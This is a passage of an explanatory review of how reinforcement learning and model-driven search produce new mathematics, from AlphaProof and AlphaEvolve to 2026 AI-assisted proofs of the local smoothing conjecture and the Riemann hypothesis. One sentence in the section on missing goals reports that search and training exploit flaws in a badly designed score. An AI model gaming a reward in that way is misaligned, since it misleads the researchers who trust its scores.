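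On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. One family of problems involves counting the words that can be spelled with a limited supply of letters. The training problems are small enough to work through case by case. A test problem might be to count the words of length $n$ that can be spelled from three letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. There are too many cases to list when $n$ is large, but one can count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter throughout, which gives 59,046 for ten-letter words. The trained model seldom switches methods in this way. Its only notable gain, of ten points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. On a problem about matrices, where the model had already got 70 per cent right before RL, training lowered accuracy by 30 points.

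These results show a risk of training on a narrow set of problems, but they don't test whether RL can discover a new strategy when that strategy would earn more reward. The practised method earned full reward on the training problems, so nothing in training favoured an alternative. If the model had trained on the problems that require switching methods, the outcome would have depended on whether it happened to switch in any of its attempts.

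In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before RL. They invented an arithmetic of eleven numbers with scrambled names and taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve problems in it. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, which is natural to find by working forwards, one operation at a time. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easier to find by working backwards. Some copies of the model learned only one method, while others saw both, assigned to problems at random.

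With RL on longer problems, copies that could use both methods quickly learned which one to use, and their accuracy rose from 47 to 96 per cent. Copies that could use only the forward method stayed below 60 per cent overall and at about 11 per cent on the problems better solved backwards. No new method appeared in any run, but RL did make existing methods more reliable. Copies that worked only backwards improved from 39 to 96 per cent on the longer problems that suit this method, but got worse if RL used only problems as short as their original examples.

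The same study then chained several problems together to test whether the model could solve them in combination. When the worked examples included chains of two, RL greatly improved the model's performance on chains of three to five. Without these two-problem chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve every part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

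### When some attempts already succeed

Qu proposes that the studies disagree because their models started from different states. If a model sometimes solves the whole problem, RL can make it do so more often. If it knows every operation but hardly ever combines them correctly, RL may or may not begin to improve it. If it lacks an operation, it needs more teaching before RL.

To test this, Qu trained three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters on two operations. One moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations in sequence, including at least one of each kind. Before RL, all three models carried out the single operations almost perfectly. Qu then trained some copies on 100 or 300 worked examples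 of combinations. The table gives pass@1, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after the same RL training.

| Worked combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.48 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.55 → 0.98 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.87 |

Without worked combinations, none of the models had solved any of the 150 test problems before RL, with 64 attempts at each. RL did not help two of the models, but it did improve Gemma. Qu later found in the training records that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL began. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. RL could build on these rare successes because the other problems needed the same skill.

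This could explain why Yuan and colleagues saw their model learn to combine skills through RL while Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't. Both models knew the separate skills, but before RL, Yuan's model may have occasionally combined them correctly by chance, and Krishnamurthy's may almost never have done so. The explanation is plausible but untested. Confirming it would require counting how often each model solved its training problems before RL.

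Qu's other results count against the idea that one must measure the separate skills. Some copies saw the second operation only inside combinations. After 300 combinations they still failed nearly every test of the operation by itself, but they occasionally solved whole problems, and RL raised their pass@1 from below 0.01 to between 0.17 and 0.40. So mastery of the separate operations, as Qu measured it, was neither enough for RL to work nor necessary. RL depended instead on the copies occasionally solving whole problems. Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate skills hasn't yet been shown to improve predictions.

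The coverage theory of Chen and colleagues makes the idea of occasional success precise. Let $\pi$ be a policy that does the task well and $\hat\pi$ the pretrained model. Their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

where the probability also runs over the problems $x$. It is the share of the good policy's answers that the pretrained model makes at least $N$ times less likely, so a low value is good. If the good policy always writes one particular proof and the model writes it once in a thousand attempts, the profile is 1 when $N$ is 100 and 0 when $N$ is 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that when the system samples about $N$ answers and keeps the best, its reward falls short of the good policy's by roughly this amount. A model therefore has good or bad coverage only relative to a number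 of attempts.

There is less theory for GRPO. Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Qu's experiment supports this, and Gemma's case indicates that the coverage must be of the problems used in training, since a test on other problems had shown no sign that RL would work.

For new ideas, the theory's main limitation is its assumption that good answers already appear reasonably often in the training text. Chen and colleagues give the example of an event so rare that it never appears in a dataset, so the model that best fits the data gives it a probability of zero. Real networks generalise, and a model can give some probability to an answer nobody has written if it has learned the parts and how to combine them. But the theory doesn't guarantee this, and where generalisation fails, RL has nothing to reinforce until a person, a teacher model or an easier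 problem supplies the missing part.

### Small models and large ones

The models in these comparisons are all small by current standards. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and Qu, Krishnamurthy and their colleagues used models with fewer than two billion. The tasks are also far simpler than research. Experiments on rotating five-digit strings show clearly when RL can start, but they are little evidence of how often a frontier model comes close to a good idea in mathematics or chemistry.

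Model size could affect the results a good deal. A larger model has usually learned more methods and carries out each one more reliably, so it should succeed at least some of the time on more problems. DeepSeek's disappointing early results with smaller models fit this. Other evidence is less clear. Bansal and colleagues found that a model four times as large scored higher both before and after RL but didn't gain more from it. In *Composition-RL*, training on pairs improved results by 29, 27, 10 and 20 percentage points for models of four, eight, 14 and 30 billion parameters, with no steady trend.

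DeepSeek-R1 shows that RL works on a much larger model, but its high scores on first attempts could come from either new skills or sharpening. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat the comparison that Yue and colleagues made, giving the model hundreds of attempts at each problem both before and after RL. On tasks that take an agent a million tokens, 256 attempts by each version would use about half a billion tokens per problem. They would also have to check the reasoning as well as the answers to rule out luck.

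## Search built around language models

When the goal is to solve a single hard problem, a model can take ten thousand attempts, as long as there is a way to recognise a solution. A program built around the model can generate attempts, test them and build on the best ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof does this with the steps of formal proofs, and its AlphaEvolve does it with computer programs. Reasoning models do some of this search themselves by writing attempts, criticisms and fresh starts in one long text.

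| Design | What the language model proposes | What judges it | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | The next step of a formal proof | A proof checker, plus a network's estimate for unfinished proofs | A tree of partial proofs, and finished proofs to train on |
| AlphaEvolve | A change to a program | A test program that runs the result and scores it | A varied collection of high-scoring programs |
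| Reasoning text | A whole attempt, with its detours and corrections | The model itself while writing, then a checker or a vote | The text so far, and the answers that pass |

### Proving theorems with AlphaProof

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The moves are tactics, and the position is what Lean displays, which is the facts that can be used and the goals that remain. In one of the paper's examples, a tactic defines $p$ as the smallest prime factor of $n!+1$, the key step in a version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

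Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. A network with three billion parameters takes the position as input and outputs possible tactics and an estimate of how many more the proof needs. If the estimate is $T$, the search gives the position a value of $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a position one tactic from the end has a value of 1 and a position ten tactics away has a value of 0.39. This value replaces the chance of winning in AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves.

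AlphaProof samples a few tactics from its network because it can't list every possible tactic, whereas AlphaZero can list every legal move. It samples more when the search keeps returning to the same position, so a rare tactic has more chances to be tried where a proof looks promising. When two tactics lead to the same position, the program merges them. This avoids some of the waste in tree search over ordinary text, where two wordings of one idea count as separate branches.

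A tactic can also split a goal into parts. In Euclid's proof, for example, one must show that $p$ is prime and that $p$ is larger than $n$. The search prioritizes the part that looks harder, because proving the easy part is useless if the hard one can't be proved.

A prover needs many theorems to practise on, whereas a Go program can start every game from the same empty board. People have written relatively few theorems in Lean, so a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, including several versions of each problem. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof can still learn from trying to prove or disprove them. It practises most on new problems and on those it solves only some of the time. The network then learns to imitate its own successful attempts by predicting the tactics in the proofs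 and disproofs that Lean accepted.

This training made the search far more efficient. The final network solved about 30 per cent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions solved a smaller share even with vastly more simulations.

If search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on that problem and variants of it. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of these variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof can solve some of them, and what it learns may help it solve the original. Training on the original alone would teach it nothing, since every attempt fails. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The times are for one of Google's AI chips, and the IMO problems exclude geometry.

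| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems (university level) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 days, training on variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 days, training on variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants produced gains that search alone couldn't. The table only partly supports this, because the first row with training also used a hundred times as much computing as the row above it. Search had already gained about ten points from a 360-fold increase in computing, so a further increase would probably have added some more.

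At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 per cent of the wrong ones for one problem and 98 per cent for another, but only 7 per cent for the hardest. After two to three days of training on each, it then proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

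Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, note that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In 2026, AI systems went from solving competition problems to proving well-known open conjectures.

### How much AlphaProof owes to human mathematics

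Some commentators compared AlphaProof to AlphaZero because it learned from proofs it generated itself, and argued that imitation played no part once the problems were in Lean. Others thought it was closer to AlphaGo, which started from human games.

The details that Hubert and colleagues published favour the comparison with AlphaGo. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Even during RL, a tenth of every training batch came from those proofs. People also wrote the million problems, and Mathlib supplied the definitions, theorems and tactics that AlphaProof combined.

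On the other hand, training AlphaProof to imitate human proofs took about 10 chip-days, while RL took about 80,000 and produced most of its strength in Lean. AlphaProof found its own proofs for the great majority of its practice statements. It seems to have taken its language, concepts and choice of problems from people and learned much of its skill in using them by itself.

Nobody has shown what would happen without the human material. A prover that began with random text would almost never write a valid tactic, so it would need another way to start. Human proofs might still become unnecessary later, as human games did in Go, but Hubert and colleagues kept them throughout and don't report a run without them. They also say that research mathematics would require the system to add new concepts to the library, which AlphaProof doesn't do.

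### Evolving programs

In many problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing or the fastest program. Unlike a proof, which is either complete or not, every attempt at such a problem can be scored, and a search can improve on the best so far. FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, used a language model to rewrite short functions that construct mathematical objects. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it produced one of the first results on open problems to come from a language model, by constructing larger cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) than any known before.

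FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of code at a time and needed millions of samples from a small model. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), rewrites whole files of hundreds of lines and usually needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator that runs any program and returns a score. In each iteration, AlphaEvolve draws one program from its database to improve and a few others as inspiration, and shows them to a language model together with their scores. The model proposes an edit. The evaluator tests the edited program, often on easy cases first to rule out bad programs using little computation, and AlphaEvolve adds promising programs to the database.

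As with Simon's safe, finding improvements one at a time takes far fewer attempts than finding them all at once, if each one raises the score by itself.

A program that scores badly now may be the best starting point for a better one, so the database has to preserve variety. AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods. One divides programs into types and keeps the best of each type, even if that type scores poorly overall. The other lets several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

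### From 49 multiplications to 48

The standard way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of smaller blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* writes methods of this kind as

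$$AB=\sum_{s=1}^{r}L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

Here $L_s(A)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $A$, and $R_s(B)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $B$. Each term multiplies these two numbers, and the fixed matrix $P_s$ determines how much of the product goes into each entry of the answer. The number of terms, $r$, is therefore the number of multiplications. For $r=48$, one has to find 2,304 coefficients that satisfy 4,096 equations exactly.

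AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these coefficients, rather than having the language model generate them directly. Novikov and colleagues began with a standard program, which fills in random coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error in the equations. The evaluator ran each new version from many random starting points, on several sizes of matrix. The score depended on the smallest number of terms that worked and on how often the program found a solution with that number. To rule out solutions that were only nearly right, the evaluator rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number before checking.

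In fifteen successive edits, the language model changed most parts of the program. It made the initial coefficients smaller and added random noise that fades during the run, which helps the program escape poor solutions early on. It also added a penalty that gradually pulls the coefficients towards whole and half numbers, so that more of the solutions remain correct after rounding. Each change is a familiar kind of technique in numerical optimisation, but the combination had to work on this problem.

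The evolved program found an exact method with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. It was the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's 49 for arithmetic of this kind. Other known methods used fewer than 49, but they couldn't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. When the new method is applied five times over to matrices with 1,024 rows, the saving of one multiplication in 49 grows to about 10 per cent. Methods with 48 multiplications now exist for rational numbers too. Epoch AI lists 48 as the best known and finding a method with fewer as an open problem.

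### Removing the evolution or weakening the model

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. They used the matrix problem and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. When they removed the evolution, so that the model saw the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems. On the matrix problem, results also got worse when they used only a small model or let AlphaEvolve edit only one part of the program. They ran each version three times.

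*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports similar results for an open-source system. On packing 32 circles into a square, only the complete version beat AlphaEvolve. For 26 circles, a simpler form of evolution reached the same result but needed more than twice as many evaluations.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that is less favourable to evolution. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, was given 25,600 attempts at each problem, and the same model was given 25,600 independent attempts. Evolution did better on two mathematical inequalities and a biology task, but worse on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns splitting a list of numbers into two halves so that no difference between members of the two halves occurs too often. Lower bounds are better on this problem, and evolution reached 0.380965 while independent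 attempts reached 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve's published 0.380924. The test was somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve, because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer. Still, it shows that one should compare evolution with a large number of plain attempts before crediting it with a discovery.

Georgiev and colleagues found that a weaker model can be more cost-effective than a stronger one. On one inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but cost about a thirtieth as much per output token, and it beat the best published bound for a few dollars. Runs that included a cheap model sometimes did better than runs that used only strong models, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

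### Sixty-seven problems

The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, and Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of DeepMind, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it for several. They also report its failures, which makes the study better evidence than a list of successes.

For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs, as it had for matrices. A call to a language model is slow, but a program the model writes can test millions of objects in a hundred seconds. Each new program started from the best object found so far, so some early programs specialised in making large improvements and later ones in making fine adjustments.

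They also asked for programs that would work for every size of a problem. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general way to construct small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite version of three-dimensional space. Deep Think then proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

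A small hint could matter more than a lot of search. For every point in the plane, a Nikodym set contains all of some line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. In a finite plane with $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that leave out roughly $q\log q$ points. Then the team told it that one could leave out about $q^{3/2}$, without explaining how, and it eventually found such sets. The model could evidently write the better construction, but the search hadn't been directed toward it before the hint. If $q$ is 10,201, the better sets leave out about a million points instead of 94,000, ignoring constant factors.

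Expert advice almost always improved the results, and AlphaEvolve did much better when specialists used it. Georgiev and colleagues consider it best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

In AlphaEvolve, the model edits a program without being able to try the edit. The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents describes a later system, AVO, which Nvidia released in March 2026. AVO gives the job to an agent that can run the code, find out what is slow, read documentation and revise its edit before submitting it. AlphaEvolve has been put to practical use. It found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it improved a program for correcting DNA sequencing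 errors, cutting one kind of error by 30 per cent.

### Searching inside the reasoning text

In AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, an ordinary program selects which attempt to continue, whereas a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 does this itself as it generates text.

In tree search, each branch usually contains only the steps that lead to it, so work on one branch can't draw on what went wrong in another. A reasoning text keeps its failed attempts, so the model can use them in later ones. For example, if an argument by induction failed because a quantity might be negative, the next attempt can deal with that first. But a reasoning text has nothing like tree search's exploration bonus to push the model away from the method it is most likely to use.

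Suppose a problem has two hard steps, and the model gets each right in one try out of ten. Without corrections, it solves the problem in about one attempt in a hundred. Now suppose it always accepts right steps, and notices four out of five wrong ones and retries them. About 36 per cent of the steps it accepts are then right, so it solves the problem in about 13 per cent of attempts. A reliable checker makes it useful to run many attempts in parallel, because it can pick out a correct one. With ten attempts, the model succeeds about 74 per cent of the time.

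Some theorem provers built around language models write proofs in Lean without a separate tree search. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes one that writes a whole proof at once and has Lean check it. It learns by RL from problems it had solved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two others. Kimina-Prover alternates between ordinary reasoning and pieces of Lean code in the same text, and the other system returns Lean's error messages to the model so the model can correct its mistakes.

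AlphaProof did much better than the early systems of this kind. With two minutes of search it solved 27.9 per cent of the Putnam problems, compared with 1.6 per cent for Kimina-Prover and 5.3 per cent for DeepSeek's second prover. But AlphaProof had an enormous amount of training, so these results don't show that tree search is the better design, and the gold medals of 2025 went to models that reason in text.

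When a model searches this way, the text it has to read keeps growing. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, point out that models become less reliable as they have more to read, even when they could do each part of the task separately. They trained models inside a program that stores the long material elsewhere and lets the model write code that sends small pieces to fresh copies of itself. After training only on short tasks, these models also did well on tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while models that read everything as one text improved less. The tasks involved finding and sorting information rather than making discoveries, but a long search for a proof also produces a growing text, and a model could hand each approach to a fresh copy.

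### Training on the problem itself

In all these designs, what the model learns about a problem can be lost once the text containing it is gone. AlphaProof avoids this by training on variants of the problem, which changes the network's weights. TTT-Discover, proposed by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, trains on the original problem alone. It can do without easier variants because its problems have graded scores, so even poor attempts can be compared.

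TTT-Discover makes 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps. Each attempt starts from an earlier solution. TTT-Discover selects that solution with a rule like AlphaZero's, but scores each solution by the best result that came from it instead of the average, because the goal is one excellent solution and it doesn't matter how bad the others are.

The training objective reflects the same goal. An attempt with reward $R$ gets the weight

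$$w=\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

and training makes it more likely if $w$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below. (A penalty for moving too far from the original model also applies.) Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Ordinary RL compares each with the average of 0.7, so it encourages both attempts at 0.9 nearly as much as the best one. With $\beta$ at 20, the weights are about 0, 0.43, 0.43 and 3.15, so training encourages only the best attempt and discourages the merely good ones. The method adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because differences between attempts shrink as they approach the record.

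Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured what training and search each contribute to writing a fast program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The table gives the running time of the best program in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starting from earlier solutions | Starting afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |
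| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| Favouring the best attempts | 1,203 | 5,274 |

Training made almost no difference when every attempt started afresh. Building on earlier solutions helped a great deal even without training, and only combining the two with the special objective beat the human programmers. These results come from one task, and a lucky early find can affect a run, but the differences are large. They fit the earlier evidence that RL needs successful attempts. Starting from a good earlier solution makes further improvement fairly likely, and training can then make such improvements more common.

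TTT-Discover lowered the bound on Erdős's problem to 0.380876, using an open model and about $500 of computing per problem. This improvement was sixteen times as large as the one AlphaEvolve had made on the best human result. TTT-Discover also improved another inequality and would have won two past programming contests. It did worse than AlphaEvolve on a third inequality and didn't beat the best human entries on a second programming task for AI chips.

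Training a large model is expensive, and when a score is low, it is unclear whether the plan or the code was at fault. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work. A small, eight-billion-parameter model proposes a change in words, a much larger model writes the code, and only the small one learns from the score. With the same large model in both cases, training only the small one cost about 58 per cent less than training the large one and scored nearly as well on a packing problem (83.2 compared with 83.7). Using a stronger model to write the code made a much bigger difference to the score, raising it to 91.9, above the best human result of 89.1.

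### When the goal, the proposer or the computing is missing

All these systems need a goal that a program can check, a model whose proposals are sometimes useful, and enough computing power to generate and test those proposals.

AlphaProof can't begin until somebody has stated the problem in Lean. Experts took more than a day to translate one of the 2024 IMO problems, and Lean's library lacked the concepts to state many olympiad geometry problems at all. AlphaEvolve needs a score that also rewards partial progress. On a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the pairs that touched, because it rises as two cylinders get closer.

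Finding such a score can take most of the effort. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the score is wrong, evolution produces solutions that exploit the flaw, and training the model on the score makes it better at exploiting it. A biologist who reviewed TTT-Discover's method for cleaning up genetic data warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to more biological insight. A reasoning model can work without a checker, but then it has to rely on its own judgement or choose the most common answer among its attempts, which favours answers it produces easily.

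If the model never proposes the right kind of step, even a perfect checker can only reject its attempts. AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of past IMO problems in number theory with its largest compute budget, but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics. Its proposals may be worse in combinatorics, though translation of those problems into Lean was also less accurate. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gives a clearer example. When a model worked without access to outside research, the score of its program for predicting the properties of molecules rose from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and then stopped improving. When the model could also look up research, the score reached 0.815. Easier variants of a theorem and the hint about Nikodym sets also make useful proposals more likely, which more checking can't do.

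With too little computing, these systems usually get weaker but still work. AlphaProof still solved a third of the IMO problems in two minutes each. Slow or expensive tests are harder to get around. TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts cost 500 dollars, or about two cents each, and no search that had to make and test real alloys could match that. AlphaEvolve can use about a hundred machine-hours to evaluate a program, but 5,000 such evaluations would keep one machine busy for 57 years. Running them in parallel shortens the wait only up to a point, because each generation of programs has to build on the results of the one before.

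## Whether the results so far contain new ideas

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By late November, a mathematician working with an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. No person had found these results before, but a new result doesn't have to contain a new idea. Somebody has to read each proof to find out whether it contains one or is an unusually thorough application of known techniques.

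### Local smoothing

A wave that starts out spread thinly around a sphere can focus near the centre and become very large there. The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, holds that the worst focusing is brief, so the wave is much less concentrated on average over a stretch of time. Analysts measure concentration with

$$\|u\|_p=\left(\int|u|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where a larger $p$ gives more weight to the peaks of the wave $u$. In $n$ dimensions, everything depends on the critical exponent $p_c=2n/(n-1)$, which is 4 in the plane and 3 in ordinary space.

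Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, explains the proof to fellow specialists and describes earlier progress. Mathematicians had already settled the two-dimensional case. In three dimensions, the results Wang lists give the full predicted gain only for $p$ of 10/3 or more. This range can't be extended on curved spaces in general, so any proof that reached $p = 3$ had to use something particular to flat space.

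Much of the earlier work cut the wave into pieces travelling in nearly the same direction and passed from one scale to the next through a chain of inequalities. Each inequality may lose information about how the pieces cancel. OpenAI's proof adds the pieces together before squaring, so the cancellation stays in the calculation. It builds a conserved quantity from the wave, using extra variables besides space and time, and one entry of that quantity, the density $\mu$, measures the square of the filtered wave. The proof then solves a Monge–Ampère equation, which prescribes the determinant of a function's second derivatives, with $\mu$ on the right-hand side. The size of the solution is roughly $\mu^{1/(n-1)}$, and multiplying it by the density gives

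$$\mu\cdot\mu^{1/(n-1)}=\mu^{n/(n-1)}\approx|u|^{2n/(n-1)}$$

which is the wave raised to exactly the critical exponent.

Wang traces this mechanism to an inequality by the mathematician Denis Serre. Serre starts from a field of positive matrices $A$ whose columns have zero divergence, meaning that nothing flows in or out at any point, and chooses a function $\psi$ by a Monge–Ampère equation. Then

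$$\left(\det(A\,D^2\psi)\right)^{1/n}\le\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(A\,D^2\psi)=\frac1n\operatorname{div}(A\nabla\psi)$$

where $D^2\psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The total of a divergence over a region depends only on the flow through its boundary, so the boundary controls what happens inside. Parts of the conserved quantity also have precedents, in older work by Friedrichs and by Kaiser and Streater.

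The proof is therefore a combination in Boden's sense, but the parts didn't fit together as they were. OpenAI's version replaces real numbers with quaternions, a four-dimensional number system. Its conservation law holds in all the variables while the Monge–Ampère equation lives on slices, and one term in the energy calculation has no definite sign, so the proof adds a correction that cancels it. Wang wrote the note for harmonic analysts who may never have met such equations, which suggests that few people in the field were likely to try them. (Wang used ChatGPT and Claude to help write it, so this expert reading also owes something to AI.)

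The Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its translation into Lean to the next day. These dates don't show how many attempts failed first. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

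Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis studied yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits. They wanted to know if a quantum computer could ever get by with exponentially fewer looks at the bits than an ordinary computer needs. After $T$ looks, the quantum computer's probability of saying yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most $2T$, with values between 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can imitate it by estimating this polynomial from a few of the bits. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

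$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3$$

The influence of a bit is the squared change in $f$ when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. It is 0.25 for $x_4$, 0.02 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0.01 for $x_3$, so reading $x_4$ removes most of the uncertainty. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the polynomial's variance and $d$ its degree, however many bits there are. The ordinary computer can then read that bit, put its value into the polynomial, find the next influential bit, and continue until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant.

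The startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence) ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system. On the third day, the system had a complete proof, which Lean accepted. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

Four researchers who had proved a special case in August 2026 have read the proof and written an exposition of it. They told PSI that the proof draws on and extends several lines of work on Boolean functions and probabilistic combinatorics, and that everything comes together "in a rather magical way". PSI names Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer among the people whose ideas it used. So this proof, too, combines existing ideas and extends some of them. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some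 more years. When he wrote, he hadn't yet understood this proof, but trusted it because of the Lean certificate and the experts who had understood it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length.

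Alpöge says that the proof descends from an argument by Stepanov, which settled a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that vanishes at all of them many times over. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with repetition, so if it vanishes $m$ times at each of $N$ points, then

$$mN\le D,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad N\le\frac{D}{m}$$

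Repeated zeros make the bound strong, but mathematicians detect them by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. The proof instead imitates repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. For a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt X$ lifts, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expects this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

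By his account, he had the two of them combining two quite different ideas, both present in a simplified setting, and he found the right situation in which to try the same thing in earnest. Claude then went far beyond him, making dozens of suggestions of this kind. His timeline begins with a result about Stepanov's method that OpenAI released on 6 October. The proof therefore drew on another company's AI and a specialist's judgment about what to try, as well as Claude's own proposals.

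It is too early to tell how valuable the central idea is. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs a day after the announcement. He adds that its length and rough state make it impossible to tell whether it contains ideas that will work elsewhere. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's description is the best available evidence, but he is describing his own discovery, made with his employer's model.

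Terence Tao had told an interviewer in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. If Alpöge's account is right, the proof used such a connection.

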